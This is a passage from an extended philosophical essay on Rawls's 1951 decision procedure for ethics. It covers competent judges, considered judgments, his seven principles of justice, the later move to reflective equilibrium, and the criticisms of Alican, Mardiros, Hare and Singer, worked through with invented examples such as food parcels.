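The investigator sets aside cases 9 and 10 because their verdicts are not stable. The need set matches the verdicts in seven of the remaining eight cases and fails only in case 8. The work set matches five. It contradicts the judges in cases 2 and 5, and in case 6 it gives no answer, because the claimants had worked equally and arrived together.

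The result depends on how many judges the investigator requires to agree before counting a verdict as stable. If eleven had to agree, five verdicts would remain, and the need set would match all five while the work set would match three. If all twelve had to agree, only cases 1, 3 and 6 would remain, and the work set would match two of these and contradict none. Requiring more agreement gives the investigator better reason to trust each verdict, but in this example requiring all twelve to agree also removes every case in which the rival principles give opposite answers.

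Rawls's last test applies to case 8. As in case 2, A is hungrier and B has worked more and waited longer, but here A is a heavy drinker, and ten judges favoured B. The investigator shows these judges that their verdict conflicts with the principle of need, which they accept and which fits their other verdicts. Suppose they conclude on reflection that the verdict was wrong. They explain that they had assumed A would trade the parcel for drink, and the stores' records show that heavy drinkers ate their parcels like everyone else. The need set has then passed, and the judges have the kind of explanation Rawls hoped for. If they had insisted that a drinker's claim really is weaker, the need set would have failed here and would have had to be amended.

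The investigator should drop case 8 rather than rescore the need set at eight out of eight. The judges reached their new verdict by consciously applying the principle, so the verdict is not intuitive and, by Rawls's condition, can't be evidence for that principle. Without case 8, the need set matches all seven remaining cases, and the work set matches four.

### The seven principles of justice

Rawls then offered his own explication, which covers only the justice of actions, not the moral worth of persons or the value of objects and activities. A problem of justice arises when two or more people make claims that would foreseeably conflict if all were satisfied. People may claim things such as food and houses, permission to pursue activities such as art or friendship, or whatever makes these goods possible. In condensed form, his principles are as follows.

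1. Judge all the conflicting claims by the same principles.
2. Presume that every claim deserves satisfaction. Refuse or modify one only because satisfying it would foreseeably interfere with another.
3. Do not refuse a claim for the sake of another unless there is good evidence that it would interfere directly and substantially. The worthier the claim, the more interference others should tolerate.
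4. Satisfy as many claims as the other principles allow, and before sacrificing one interest to another, look for a way to secure the benefits of both.
5. Use only means that one can reasonably show to serve the interest in question. If the means affect other interests, weigh those too.
6. Rank claims by strength. A claim is stronger the more its bearer has the need, want or liking that the good in question satisfies.
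7. Satisfy equal claims equally. If that is impossible, choose among them by an impartial lottery, such as drawing the highest card. Satisfy unequal claims in order of strength.

Rawls (1986), in *Justicia como equidad*, a Spanish collection that includes the *Outline*, describes this list as provisional. He had paid little attention to whether the principles were independent, simple or elegant. He considered these qualities luxuries, to be pursued only after someone had found a fruitful statement of the principles needed.

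Some of the principles mainly regulate how people should argue about claims. For example, one requires people to judge all claims by the same principles but doesn't specify those principles. The instruction to look for a way of securing both benefits is more definite. In the quarrel between the nurse and the student, following it would mean that the student moves to the laundry room. If there is no laundry room, the principles give much less guidance. Rawls's method of ranking claims by strength applies to claims to shares of the same good, and he provides no similar measure for comparing one person's sleep with another's music. Competent judges were split on that case, so there was no considered judgment for the explication to match, and the lack of an answer is not a failure.

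For food, Rawls says that the relevant characteristic is the need for food and that someone should devise a test of it. He says the number of letters in a claimant's surname is irrelevant, and his definition of a relevant characteristic also excludes work. On the invented figures above, his principles would match the judges' verdicts in cases 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. They would miss cases 4 and 7, because he would have two equally hungry people draw cards, whereas the judges favoured the one who had waited longer. A queue is not an impartial lottery in his sense, since people who live near the store have a better chance of arriving first. His principles would also miss case 8, so they would match five verdicts out of eight, the same score as the work set.

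Alican doubts that the agreement Rawls required would ever support these principles. He points out that principles of social welfare and principles of laissez-faire, which leave distribution to the market, might both fit the judgments of competent people. Economists and lawmakers do disagree about such systems, and their disagreement doesn't show that either side lacks a mark of competence or has broken a condition. Alican concludes that Rawls could defend his principles only dogmatically. This objection is stronger against ranking claims by need than against demanding good evidence of interference, which both sides of an economic dispute could accept. But Rawls offered the seven principles together, and he had no record of verdicts to show that competent judges outside his own tradition would decide as the principles require.

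Rawls also used the principles to define a just state of affairs as one that satisfies the same interests that would be satisfied if everyone who helped bring it about had applied the principles intelligently. Observing a situation at a single moment therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is just. Two households may have equal amounts of food in March, but whether that is just depends on what each needed in January and on what people did in between.

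### The Inquisition and freedom of belief

Rawls illustrated his principles with the case of freedom of speech and thought rather than an imaginary one. He thought it was best in ethics, as in the theory of knowledge, to start from the most secure results, and he looked for these in decisions that moralists, jurists and others had reached after long discussion.

Rawls describes the Inquisition as justifying itself by arguing that heretics who taught their views would increase the number of the damned, and so substantially interfere with other people's interest in salvation. He accepted for the sake of argument that this interest is pre-eminent, but objected that no evidence acceptable by the standards of inductive logic supports the belief that heresy sends people to hell. Under his principles, no one may refuse a claim without such evidence of interference, so the Inquisition's proceedings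 were unjust. He modelled this requirement on the "clear and present danger" rule for decisions about free speech.

The argument does not rely on the Inquisition's cruelty or on its theology being false. But an inquisitor would reply that inductive standards do not apply to salvation. Rawls's procedure rules out this reply because a competent judge must be willing to use inductive logic in deciding what to believe. The inquisitor may therefore fail to qualify as a judge. This requirement does not break the rule against selecting judges by their verdicts, since it concerns how a person forms beliefs, but here it excludes many of the people who would have given the opposite verdict.

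Rawls then considered the opposite kind of persecution, in which an institution forbids anyone to believe anything without adequate evidence and represses those who do. He judged this unjust too, because claims deserve satisfaction unless they interfere with others, and holding an unsupported belief does not necessarily affect anyone else. Scientists often believe a hypothesis before they can show it is true, and nobody thinks they act unjustly by working on it. Religious believers often grant that their faith goes beyond the evidence. Some people think they are mistaken, but believers and unbelievers agree that having a faith is not unjust.

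Rawls drew a general rule from these two cases. People may believe what they see fit so long as they do not endanger others, and an action that affects other people's interests is just only if the evidence puts the beliefs behind it beyond reasonable doubt. He distinguished such rules from principles. A rule summarizes the results of applying the principles to a common type of case, and people are justified in following it if the summary is accurate. By that standard his own rule is too strict, because the principle requires only a reasonable expectation of interference, which is less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A health officer who closes a market because an infection is probably spreading there could satisfy the principle and still break the rule.

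The example has the same gap as the dissertation's example when used to illustrate the method. Rawls showed that two of his principles lead to a conclusion his readers already accepted, but he collected no verdicts on particular conflicts. The moralists and jurists he had in mind had also presumably reasoned from principles much of the time, and decisions reached that way would not be intuitive, so they would not count as considered judgments.

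### From a decision back to the judges

Rawls worried that readers would mistake his procedure for a way to discover moral principles. He knew of no method that could guarantee a discovery and expected that finding a successful explication would take ingenuity. He preferred to call his account a description of "justification stated in reverse", because the *Outline* moves from judges to their judgments, then to principles and finally to decisions, while someone justifying a decision moves in the opposite direction.

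Suppose a clerk at one of the food stores gives the last parcel to the hungrier of two people, and the other person demands a justification. The clerk first shows that the principles of justice, which rank claims to food by need, yield this decision on the facts. If the other person asks why anyone should accept those principles, the clerk shows that they have passed the four tests. If asked to go further, the clerk describes the judges and the conditions under which they gave their verdicts. If the other person is still not satisfied, the last justification the clerk can offer is Rawls's comparison with inductive logic.

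Rawls counts a particular judgment as rational if justifiable principles yield it, or could have been its ground. Someone can therefore decide intuitively, as a clerk might when handing over a parcel with no principle in mind, and learn afterwards that the decision was rational. A critic shows that a decision was unjust by showing that a competent person applying the principles would have decided differently. Each principle the decision violates is another reason against it, and during a discussion these reasons may add up to a decisive case.

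Rawls foresaw the objection that a decision might pass through this whole chain and still not be justified. He replied that the objector may be expecting too much, perhaps a deduction of the decision from a synthetic a priori proposition (a truth about the world knowable by reason alone). Rawls held that such a deduction is logically impossible, and that moral decisions and principles can have only the kind of justification that beliefs and the rules of evidence have. This reply answers an objector who wants a deduction, but not one who asks only for a reason to think that competent judges tend to be right about morality.

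He also expected people to object that no principles would ever pass his tests, and answered, as before, that the only way to find out was to produce some and test them. Alican suggests a weaker objection, that some principles may pass but be useless. Nearly all competent judges would agree that parents may not hire assassins to get their children out of the house, but nobody needs help with that question. People do want help with the question of abortion, and competent judges would not agree about it. The more substantial the judgments an investigator includes, the less agreement there will be, so Alican thinks the procedure comes dangerously close to justifying only what everyone already believes.

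Rawls's test of settling disputes offers a possible reply. Principles drawn from easy cases might also resolve hard ones, just as a theory that fits known facts sometimes predicts surprising ones. Alican considers a similar hope, that a small base of agreement could gradually grow, and calls it wishful thinking because people still disagree about abortion and gun control. That disagreement shows that their present agreement hasn't been enough, but not what would happen if someone stated good principles and competent judges discussed them freely. Rawls had also asked only for a procedure strong enough to decide some cases. In 1951 he had little to support his side beyond the seven principles and the remarks on freedom of belief, and he ended the paper hoping to offer something more constructive later.

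## Objections to the 1951 procedure and Rawls's changes by 1971

Rawls offered something more constructive in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but by then he had given up much of the 1951 procedure. The book drops the class of competent judges and several of the conditions on their verdicts. Rawls wrote that he was still following the general point of view of the earlier paper, so he may not have meant these changes as answers to critics. But they bear on the complaints that the 1951 procedure assumes part of the morality it is meant to test and that it could justify only principles nobody disputes.

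### Moral assumptions in the choice of judges

In 1952 A. M. Mardiros published a reply to Rawls called "A Circular Procedure in Ethics". A charge of circularity could mean that the definition of competence requires judges to accept the principle under test, but Rawls forbids this. It could also mean that whoever selects the judges relies on moral beliefs when deciding which characteristics to look for. Rawls is open to this second charge, because a selector can rely on such beliefs without breaking his rule.

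Sympathetic knowledge is the clearest case, because it requires a judge to decide as if every interest were equally their own. A nobleman might understand exactly what hunger means to his tenants, and even appraise their interest with care, but believe that the comfort of well-born people matters more morally. He would then refuse to decide as if the tenants' interest were his own. The mark excludes him for holding this moral view, although it does not mention the view.

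Rawls's wording also limits whose interests a judge must consider. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* asks for sympathetic knowledge of human interests, and it treats an interest as something a person has expressly claimed. Someone could therefore have all four marks of a competent judge without ever having considered what pain is like for a pig. If competent judges agreed that farmers may treat pigs as they like, their agreement would be poor evidence for that view, because the procedure had not required them to imagine the pigs' experience.

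How much this matters depends on the principle under test. Two of Rawls's seven principles closely resemble the marks. One requires people to judge all conflicting claims by the same principles, and the judges already treat every interest with equal care. Another allows people to refuse a claim only on evidence that inductive logic would accept, and the judges are already willing to use inductive logic. Their agreement is weak evidence for either principle, because Rawls chose the judges partly for these habits. However, none of the marks requires ranking claims to food by need. Judges with all four marks could favour the harder worker or the person who has waited longer, so their agreement on need would be real evidence for ranking by need.

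Rawls could reply that anyone who selects judges has to assume something, and that people on both sides of most disputes want an impartial person to decide. This reply works for the nurse and the student, who disagree about a trumpet, but not for the nobleman, who disputes whether a judge should be impartial. Anyone who certifies a judge by Rawls's marks should therefore not present the judge as neutral on questions that the marks already settle, such as whether birth or species makes an interest count for less.

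Roderick Firth faced a similar problem in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). He proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, has no particular interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth could not add that the observer is virtuous, because that would explain one moral term with another.

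Firth's ideal observer has much the same qualities as Rawls's judges, but to a perfect degree. Firth was analysing what moral words mean, which Rawls had declined to do. If Firth's analysis is correct, the ideal observer can't be mistaken about what is right, because calling an act right means that the observer would approve of it. Rawls's judges, unlike the ideal observer, are real people, and their limited knowledge and sympathy will sometimes lead them to judge wrongly.

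### Whether only platitudes would pass

The other complaint is that the procedure is sterile. Alican argues that the verdicts that pass the stability condition are mostly too obvious to support a useful principle. He adds that it would not help to start from basic judgments, such as that murder is wrong, instead of the judgments people derive from them, because people who agree that murder is wrong still reach opposite conclusions about abortion.

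That exchange is about a different kind of judgment from the ones Rawls collected. In the 1951 procedure, a considered judgment is a verdict on a particular conflict between people, so "murder is wrong" would not be one. Alican's examples, hired assassins and abortion, are also extreme, and most everyday conflicts lie between them. The nurse and the student sincerely disagree, but impartial neighbours may nearly all side with the nurse. Stability requires agreement only among the judges, so a principle drawn from such verdicts could imply something that one of the parties doesn't already believe.

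A more serious difficulty is that rival principles may fit the agreed cases equally well. In a village where the hungriest people have always done the most work, the principles of need and of work would both match every verdict, but they would give opposite answers about a hungry man too ill to work. A satisfactory explication of all considered judgments could therefore leave room for a competing one, contrary to what Alican says.

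Rawls's third test, whether a principle can settle disputed and new cases, is designed for this situation. The investigator puts the sick man's case to the judges, shows them what each principle implies, and sees which answer they accept after discussion. Alican is right that this test also demands near-universal agreement. But the stability condition requires judges to agree before anyone has stated a principle, whereas under the third test they can start divided and come to agree. The objection is strongest when they stay divided. In that case the procedure justifies neither answer, and a person it certified on easy cases would have no special authority on the hard one.

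Rawls's fourth test answers the charge that the procedure merely endorses accepted opinion. It allows a principle to overturn a verdict that the judges share. But the principle's support must come from their other verdicts, so it can correct a shared prejudice only if some of those verdicts already conflict with the prejudice.

Alican suggests that Rawls could save the procedure by offering it to a community of sufficiently like-minded people instead of to everyone. This would make agreement much easier to find, but it would also limit a certificate's usefulness, because it would not settle the disagreement between the two hospitals with opposite beliefs about age.

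### Examples that did not follow the method

Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila found that the dissertation's examples do not follow Rawls's method, and they make the same criticism of the *Outline*. They add that Rawls called explication a heuristic device, an aid to finding principles, but described no steps for getting from a set of verdicts to a principle. This second criticism is a little unfair, because he had not promised a method of discovery, and scientists may also guess a law before they test it. It is more damaging that he tested his principles against general beliefs instead of verdicts on actual conflicts.

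Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila do not think the original method is hopeless, and they find an example of it in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle observes that a trainer gives each athlete the amount of food that suits that athlete, neither too much nor too little. He generalises that experts in any craft aim at a middle amount relative to the person, and then argues that virtuous people do the same in their actions. He begins, as Rawls wanted to, with particular decisions by people who are good at making them. But other people can see whether the trainer's athletes grow stronger, which gives them a reason to trust the trainer that nobody has for trusting a moral judge.

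### Punishment and induction in 1955

Rawls had named the dispute over punishment as one that a good principle might settle, and he returned to it in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955). Retributivists hold that punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve it, while utilitarians hold that only its good effects justify it. Critics of utilitarianism objected that it would permit officials to punish an innocent person whenever doing so deterred enough criminals.

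Rawls answered by separating the justification of a practice from the justification of an action within it. If a boy asks his father why a certain man went to prison, the father should say that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in prison at all, the father should talk about protecting society. The retributive answer suits a judge applying the law, and the utilitarian answer suits a legislator deciding whether to have such a law. A judge who punished an innocent man for the public good would break the rules of the practice, even if the practice exists for that purpose.

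Rawls also changed his account of rules. In 1951 he described them as summaries of what principles imply in common types of case. In 1955 he argued that some rules instead create the actions they govern, as the rules of football make a free kick possible. The competent judge of 1951 weighed all the interests afresh in each case, but a person who holds an office under such rules is not free to do so. Anyone appointing someone to such an office would also need to know whether the candidate can keep to its rules.

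Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila regard this paper as the turning point in Rawls's method. In it he began with two conflicting theories, found what was right in each, and limited both until they were compatible. They compare this with how Aristotle treated respected opinions, and conclude that Rawls was already using reflective equilibrium sixteen years before his book. They make a good case about Rawls's practice, but he still described his aim in the language of the *Outline*.

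The new practice let Rawls work on questions about which competent people disagree, which partly answers the charge of sterility. But he no longer filtered the evidence. He said only that intelligent and sensitive persons had held each of the two theories. He did not ask whether these people had the four marks, and he offered no evidence that nearly all of them would accept his solution, as the third test requires.

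At about the same time, Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (usually dated 1955, though Alican lists a London edition of 1954) argued that people justify rules of induction and particular inferences by adjusting each to the other. Suppose a rule says that nobody may draw a conclusion from fewer than a thousand cases. If five people drink from a well and die within the hour, everyone else will conclude that the well is dangerous and amend the rule. In other cases people keep the rule and give up the inference, as doctors do when they stop trusting a remedy that nobody has tested properly. Goodman held that there is no further justification to look for. Mikhail explains that Goodman thought philosophers had drawn too sharp a line between justifying induction and describing how people ordinarily practise it.

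Rawls had already let principles correct judgments in his dissertation, so he cannot have learned that part of reflective equilibrium from Goodman, although Mikhail says the idea originally derived from Goodman's account. In 1971, Rawls cited Goodman for "parallel remarks" about deduction and induction.

Alican thinks W. V. Quine is as likely as Goodman to have influenced Rawls, since Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" appeared in the *Philosophical Review* in January 1951, one issue before the *Outline*. Rawls later acknowledged a debt to Quine's account of justification and traced his own view back to Aristotle. Goodman may have encouraged him to treat judgments and principles as equals, whereas in 1951 the principles mostly had to fit the judgments. The change makes the method more flexible, but a person's verdicts no longer provide a fairly fixed standard for testing anything.

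### What survived in 1971

The main argument of *A Theory of Justice* depends on an imagined choice. Rawls asks which principles people would agree on for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents, social position or idea of a good life. He calls this lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. The original position is his preferred version of the situation in which they choose. He then checks the chosen principles against the considered judgments of real people. The marks and conditions of 1951 therefore have a smaller role, as the table shows.

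| Requirement in 1951 | By 1971 | In *A Theory of Justice* |
|---|---|---|
| *Marks of the judge* | | |
| Normal intelligence | Weakened | Anyone past a certain age with the necessary mental capacity normally has a sense of justice |
| Knowledge | Weakened | Rawls presumes the ability and opportunity to decide correctly |
| Reasonableness | Weakened | Rawls presumes a desire to decide correctly |
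| Sympathetic knowledge | Gone | The veil of ignorance keeps self-interest from biasing the choice of principles |
| *Conditions on the verdict* | | |
| Immunity from consequences | Weakened | Leave out judgments made when upset or frightened |
| Nothing to gain | Kept | Leave out judgments made when one stands to gain |
| Actual, familiar conflict | Gone | Use any judgments one is prepared to make about institutions or actions |
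| Inquiry and a fair hearing | Weakened | Circumstances must favour deliberation |
| Certitude | Kept | Leave out judgments made with hesitation or little confidence |
| Stability | Gone | One person's judgments are enough to begin with |
| Intuitive judgment | Gone | Judgments that a person has revised to fit a principle count too |

By 1971, considered judgments are those that people make when the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply. This definition is easier to use than the 1951 list of conditions because readers can test a theory themselves, without finding a panel of judges or waiting for a dispute. They can also use their convictions about broad questions, such as whether religious intolerance is unjust. The 1951 conditions would have excluded these convictions because they are not verdicts on particular conflicts. Rawls was in effect admitting the kind of evidence he had been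 using since his dissertation.

These changes make it harder to assess somebody else. An employer can check whether the postman inquired into the facts and heard both neighbours, but may have to take his word on whether he was upset or hesitant. Rawls now presumes that the person has the ability and desire to judge well, but a certifier needs to find out whether that is true.

Rawls's most important change was to drop the requirement of sympathetic knowledge. In 1951 impartiality was a trait of character, which the judge exercised by learning everyone's interests and imagining having them. People in the original position are impartial because they don't know which interests are theirs, and Rawls assumes that they take no interest in one another's interests. The argument therefore depends less on finding unusually fair-minded people. The change also brings Rawls somewhat closer to Firth, because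 the people behind the veil are imaginary and no institution can appoint them.

Readers of the book disagree about how completely Rawls broke with the 1951 procedure. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends him against his early critics R. M. Hare and Peter Singer by arguing that Rawls still counts only judgments on which competent judges agree. This fits the 1951 paper but is hard to reconcile with the book, where Rawls declines to ask whether one person's principles are the same as another's. He assumes that they are roughly the same, or that people divide along a few familiar lines.

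Weissbord, in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, finds a strong but tacit reliance on the 1951 notion of intuition throughout Rawls's 1971 book. This is partly right, since Rawls still begins with judgments that people "now make intuitively". But he no longer requires those judgments to be free of principles. In 1951 a considered judgment included no reasons, whereas in 1971 he wants principles that would lead people to the same judgments and to the reasons they give for them.

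### One person's sense of justice and the analogy with grammar

Rawls explained his new starting point by comparing moral theory with the study of grammar. English speakers say "a big red bus" and notice something odd about "a red big bus", though few could state a rule. A linguist looks for principles that draw the same distinctions as the speakers. Rawls, citing Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), proposed that a theory of justice should first describe people's sense of justice in this way.

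The analogy with grammar explains why Rawls no longer needed a class of judges. He wrote in the 1971 text that describing one person's sense of grammar would reveal much about the general structure of language, in a sentence that Mikhail quotes and Rawls later cut. He thought an account of one educated person's sense of justice would likewise be a good beginning. He wrote that only the views of the reader and the author count for the purposes of the book.

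The analogy also gives considered judgments a new purpose. Linguists distinguish a speaker's knowledge of the language, which they call competence, from performance, which includes slips the speaker makes when tired or distracted. Mikhail reads Rawls as making the same distinction, so that considered judgments show a person's moral capacity without distortion. Every normal speaker has competence in this sense, whereas in 1951 Rawls used the term for what made some people better judges than others.

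Rawls also changed his mind about how complex the principles could be. In 1951 he required that an average competent person be able to understand and apply them. By 1971 he expected them to go far beyond everyday maxims, as a linguist's rules go beyond those in a school grammar, and thought they might eventually require fairly sophisticated mathematics. More complex principles allow a more accurate description, but they make it harder for the person who loses a dispute to check whether someone has applied them correctly.

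The analogy with grammar hinders certification more than it helps. Nobody needs to certify a native speaker, because what native speakers find acceptable largely settles what is grammatical in their dialect. Someone from Glasgow and someone from Texas can speak differently without either being wrong, but if they disagree about whether slavery is just, both will say that at least one of them is wrong. A perfect description of a slaveholder's sense of justice would let us predict his verdicts but would not give anyone a reason to follow them.

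### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls thought that describing people's moral judgments was not enough, because people also change those judgments when they see the principles behind them. He called the state they reach when their principles and judgments fit together "reflective equilibrium". Mikhail points out that Rawls defined it as a state of affairs, although many writers call it a method. It is an equilibrium because the principles and judgments coincide, and reflective because the person knows which principles the judgments fit and what those principles follow from.

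Mikhail also notices that Rawls describes this state in two ways. In section 4, a theorist reaches it while looking for the best description of the imagined choice. If the people choosing know their own religion, members of the largest one will press for principles that let them suppress the others. Most readers are surer that persecution is unjust than that this is a fair way to choose, so they change the description to hide each person's religion. The principles may also imply that talented people have no special claim to high pay. A reader who had thought otherwise might give up that judgment after deciding that talent is a matter of luck. The theorist keeps adjusting the description and the judgments until the principles match the judgments.

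In section 9, a person reaches the equilibrium by comparing several accounts of their own sense of justice, then either revising their judgments to fit one or keeping their original judgments. One version of the equilibrium is about justifying principles and the other is about describing a mind. Mikhail argues that the two are compatible, because the principles that describe people's sense of justice could also be the ones it would be rational to choose. He adds that this requirement of rational choice has no counterpart in linguistics or in Goodman's account of induction. The requirement is therefore Rawls's best answer to the complaint that he has only described what people think, although it depends on readers accepting that the imagined choice is fair.

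The food stores example shows the change from 1951 most clearly. Under the 1951 conditions, the investigator had to drop the heavy drinker's case once the judges had revised their verdict to fit the principle of need. By 1971, the revised verdict counts as evidence, because the best account of a person's sense of justice is the one that matches their judgments after reflection. Rawls thereby gave up his main safeguard against circularity in the evidence, but his method could now take account of what people learn instead of being tied to their initial opinions.

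Reflective equilibrium is also a much weaker requirement for a verdict than the stability condition was. It may hold for one person at one time, and a new argument or case can upset it. Rawls preferred the kind reached after considering rival theories and the arguments for them, later known as wide reflective equilibrium, but he doubted that anyone could reach it fully. A certifier who finds that someone's judgments and principles fit together learns that the person is consistent and has thought about morality. The nobleman could meet that standard too, if he had thought hard enough about the privileges of birth.

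Rawls expected critics to complain that he was appealing to the mere fact of agreement. He replied in section 87 that a justification is an argument addressed to people who disagree with us, or to ourselves when we are undecided, and so has to start from something both sides accept. A proof only shows how statements are connected, and it justifies its conclusion to those who accept the premises. O'Neil agrees that some appeal to a moral consensus is unavoidable. Alican accepts that people may share basic moral beliefs, but objects that a theory begs the question if it needs them to agree on the substantive issues beforehand.

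The 1951 procedure was meant to let the hospital staff choose a judge without agreeing on any moral question. Under the 1971 version, they would need to share some moral convictions before the argument could start. If they did, they might arrive at principles for allocating the last intensive-care bed, but they would be no closer to knowing which candidate to appoint.

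## The attacks by Hare and Singer, 1973–1974

*A Theory of Justice* won acclaim in newspapers as well as philosophy journals, but two critics soon attacked its method. R. M. Hare, then the leading moral philosopher in Britain, reviewed the book in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1973. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher who had studied with Hare at Oxford, published "Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium" in *The Monist* the following year. Both denied that agreeing with people's considered judgments makes a moral theory better justified. If they were right, the verdicts of the competent judges in Rawls's 1951 procedure might not justify anything either.

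Utilitarians had the most to gain from the attack, because their opponents had long argued from examples, such as H. J. McCloskey's case of a sheriff who can frame one innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people. Utilitarianism seems to tell the sheriff to frame the man, but most people feel sure that he should not, and McCloskey took this to be a decisive objection to the theory. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, described such arguments as an ad hoc device until Rawls built them into a method. The sheriff's case counts against utilitarianism if a theory has to fit considered judgments, but a utilitarian can ignore it if those judgments deserve no trust.

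### Hare's review

Hare's review ran to about 10,000 words, and the editor printed it in two parts. Hare ended by predicting that the book would waste a good many people's time. In *John Rawls and R. M. Hare*, Kuklick (2022) calls the review impassioned and irate, and connects it with the two men's temperaments and the rivalry between English and American philosophy as well as their arguments. Rawls had almost ignored Hare's theory, citing him four times in footnotes.

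Hare also had personal reasons to distrust shared convictions. He spent three and a half years of the Second World War as a prisoner of the Japanese, and he later wrote that examples of cultural diversity had made him stop believing in a universal moral standard known by intuition.

His main argument, which Weissbord quotes at length, runs roughly as follows.

1. Rawls tests his theory against the judgments that he and other people make after careful thought, so that disagreement with them counts against the theory.
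2. It is a fact about these people that they make these judgments.
3. A theory that one can check against such facts is an anthropological theory about what people think they ought to do.
4. A moral principle is about what people ought to do, and people can be wrong about that.
5. Rawls's test therefore cannot show that his principles are correct.
6. A study of the logic of moral words might show how to argue for moral principles, but Rawls pays too little attention to it.
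7. All that is left in favour of the principles is that Rawls and like-minded readers agree, which Hare calls a "cosy unanimity".

An anthropologist might visit an island where everyone, after careful thought, says that widows should not inherit land. She finds a few principles that predict the islanders' verdict on every disputed estate. Her theory is good if its predictions are correct. But a widow who asks whether she ought to lose her farm still has no answer, because the principles only predict what her neighbours think, which she already knew.

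The second and fourth premises are hard to deny. The first is only partly fair to Rawls, because he lets principles overturn judgments as well as the reverse. Hare replies that Rawls has tailored his theory at every point to fit his own intuitions, and would have changed it if its results had not suited him. Rawls did adjust his description of the original position in this way. But a reader who gives up a belief about the high pay of talented people because it conflicts with a principle is not tailoring the theory to that belief.

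The third premise is the weakest. Mikhail objects that the critics ignore Rawls's 1951 claim that a successful explication of considered judgments creates a presumption in favour of its principles. That claim makes sense if the judges are reliable. If ten experienced doctors diagnose measles, their agreement is evidence that the patient has it. A record of verdicts could likewise be evidence about what is just, even though each entry reports only what somebody thought.

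The presumption can only be as strong as the reasons for trusting the people whose judgments the principles fit. Doctors earn trust when their patients recover. In place of such evidence, Rawls offered the four marks of a competent judge and the conditions on a verdict in 1951, whereas in 1971 he presumed that people have the ability and the desire to judge correctly. Mikhail's reply therefore defends the 1951 article better than the 1971 book, which Hare was reviewing.

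### Why Hare calls Rawls both an intuitionist and a subjectivist

Hare accuses Rawls of both intuitionism and subjectivism, which look incompatible. Intuitionists usually hold that some moral truths exist whatever anyone thinks, and that people can recognise them without inferring them from anything else. Subjectivists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on somebody's opinions or attitudes.

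Hare can charge Rawls with both intuitionism and subjectivism because the charges concern different parts of the method. Rawls checks his theory against intuitions, as an intuitionist would, and he wrote that there is no reason to suppose we can avoid all appeals to them. But he does not claim that intuitions detect moral facts, and his stated practical aim is "reasonably reliable agreement in judgment". If two intuitionists disagree about whether widows should inherit, each can say that the other has failed to see the truth. Hare thinks Rawls cannot say this, because Rawls's method makes the truth of a theory depend on its agreement with people's opinions. Whether Rawls is right about justice would then depend on whether his readers agree with him.

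In *Dialogue with R. M. Hare* (1978), Hare compared Rawls with his Harvard colleague Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* opposes the redistribution of wealth that Rawls defended. Hare said it was curious that two people with such similar backgrounds had written books with opposite politics, and concluded that "we can't depend on people's intuitions agreeing".

This is a fair point against a book in which only the author's and the reader's views count, but it is poor evidence about competent judges. Rawls and Nozick disagreed over theories of a whole society's institutions, and they might still have given the same verdict on the nurse and the trumpeter.

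O'Neil answers that Rawls relies on judgments that command a consensus, not on intuitions as such. This is true of the 1951 paper, which did not credit judges with a special power of seeing moral truths. Hare could still object that a consensus is only a widely held opinion. O'Neil also replies that objectivity, in ethics as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles.

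That reply leaves open what makes a procedure rational. Astrologers could agree on careful rules for drawing up horoscopes and check each other's work without giving anyone a reason to believe the results. A procedure for justifying principles needs starting points that deserve some confidence, and Hare denies that moral opinions do.

Hare expected Rawls to say that any justification must proceed from some consensus. He accepted that people arguing about morals need to agree beforehand on the facts, the interests of the parties and the rules of logic. But he thought agreement on substantial moral questions should result from the argument. The two hospitals with opposite beliefs about age could have used such a method without first settling their dispute.

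### Hare's alternative

Hare believed that the logic of moral words supplied the method. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that moral judgments are prescriptive, meaning that they guide action somewhat as commands do. He also held that they are universalizable, so anyone who makes a moral judgment must accept the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, including cases where they would be the one to lose out.

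Suppose a clerk at one of the food stores says that a hungry man who is too ill to work ought to get nothing because he has done no work. On Hare's account, the clerk has also prescribed that he himself should get nothing if he is ever hungry and too ill to work. Most people will not accept that prescription when they vividly imagine being in that situation, so they have to withdraw what they said about the man. To start, the argument requires only that the clerk use the word "ought" and know what he wants, not that he share a moral opinion with anyone.

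Hare's requirement that we imagine ourselves in other people's positions resembles the use of imagination in what Rawls called sympathetic knowledge. Rawls made it a qualification for judging, whereas Hare thought the meaning of moral words requires it of everyone who uses them. If Hare is right, someone selecting judges need not assume that impartiality is good, because people who say "ought" have already committed themselves to a kind of impartiality.

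But the argument fails if the clerk accepts the prescription. Hare called such a person a fanatic and, as Kuklick explains, treated him as a moral being whom logic alone might not defeat. The nobleman who thinks that the comfort of the well born matters more could be a fanatic in this sense. He only has to say sincerely that his own hunger should matter less if he were a tenant. Rawls's definition excludes him by assuming that he is wrong. Hare's method doesn't assume this, but it may not change the nobleman's mind.

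Hare later tried to derive more from the same logic. Reviewing Hare's book *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes what the theory would imply for a libertarian who thinks property rights inviolable and a socialist who wants progressive taxation. If both consider what they mean by "right" and "wrong", they should discover that they are already committed to choosing the system that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. Nagel compares this to pulling a large moral rabbit out of a small linguistic hat. His doubt seems reasonable, because the libertarian can accept that his judgment applies to everyone, himself included, and still deny that satisfying preferences is what makes a social system right.

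Hare was right that Rawls had mostly set aside the meaning of moral words. This would be a serious fault only if principles could be justified mainly by what those words mean, and Hare did not show that they could.

### Singer on whose judgments count

Singer's 1974 article began from Rawls's suggestion that Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who wrote *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), had also used reflective equilibrium. Singer denied this and argued that the method was bad anyway.

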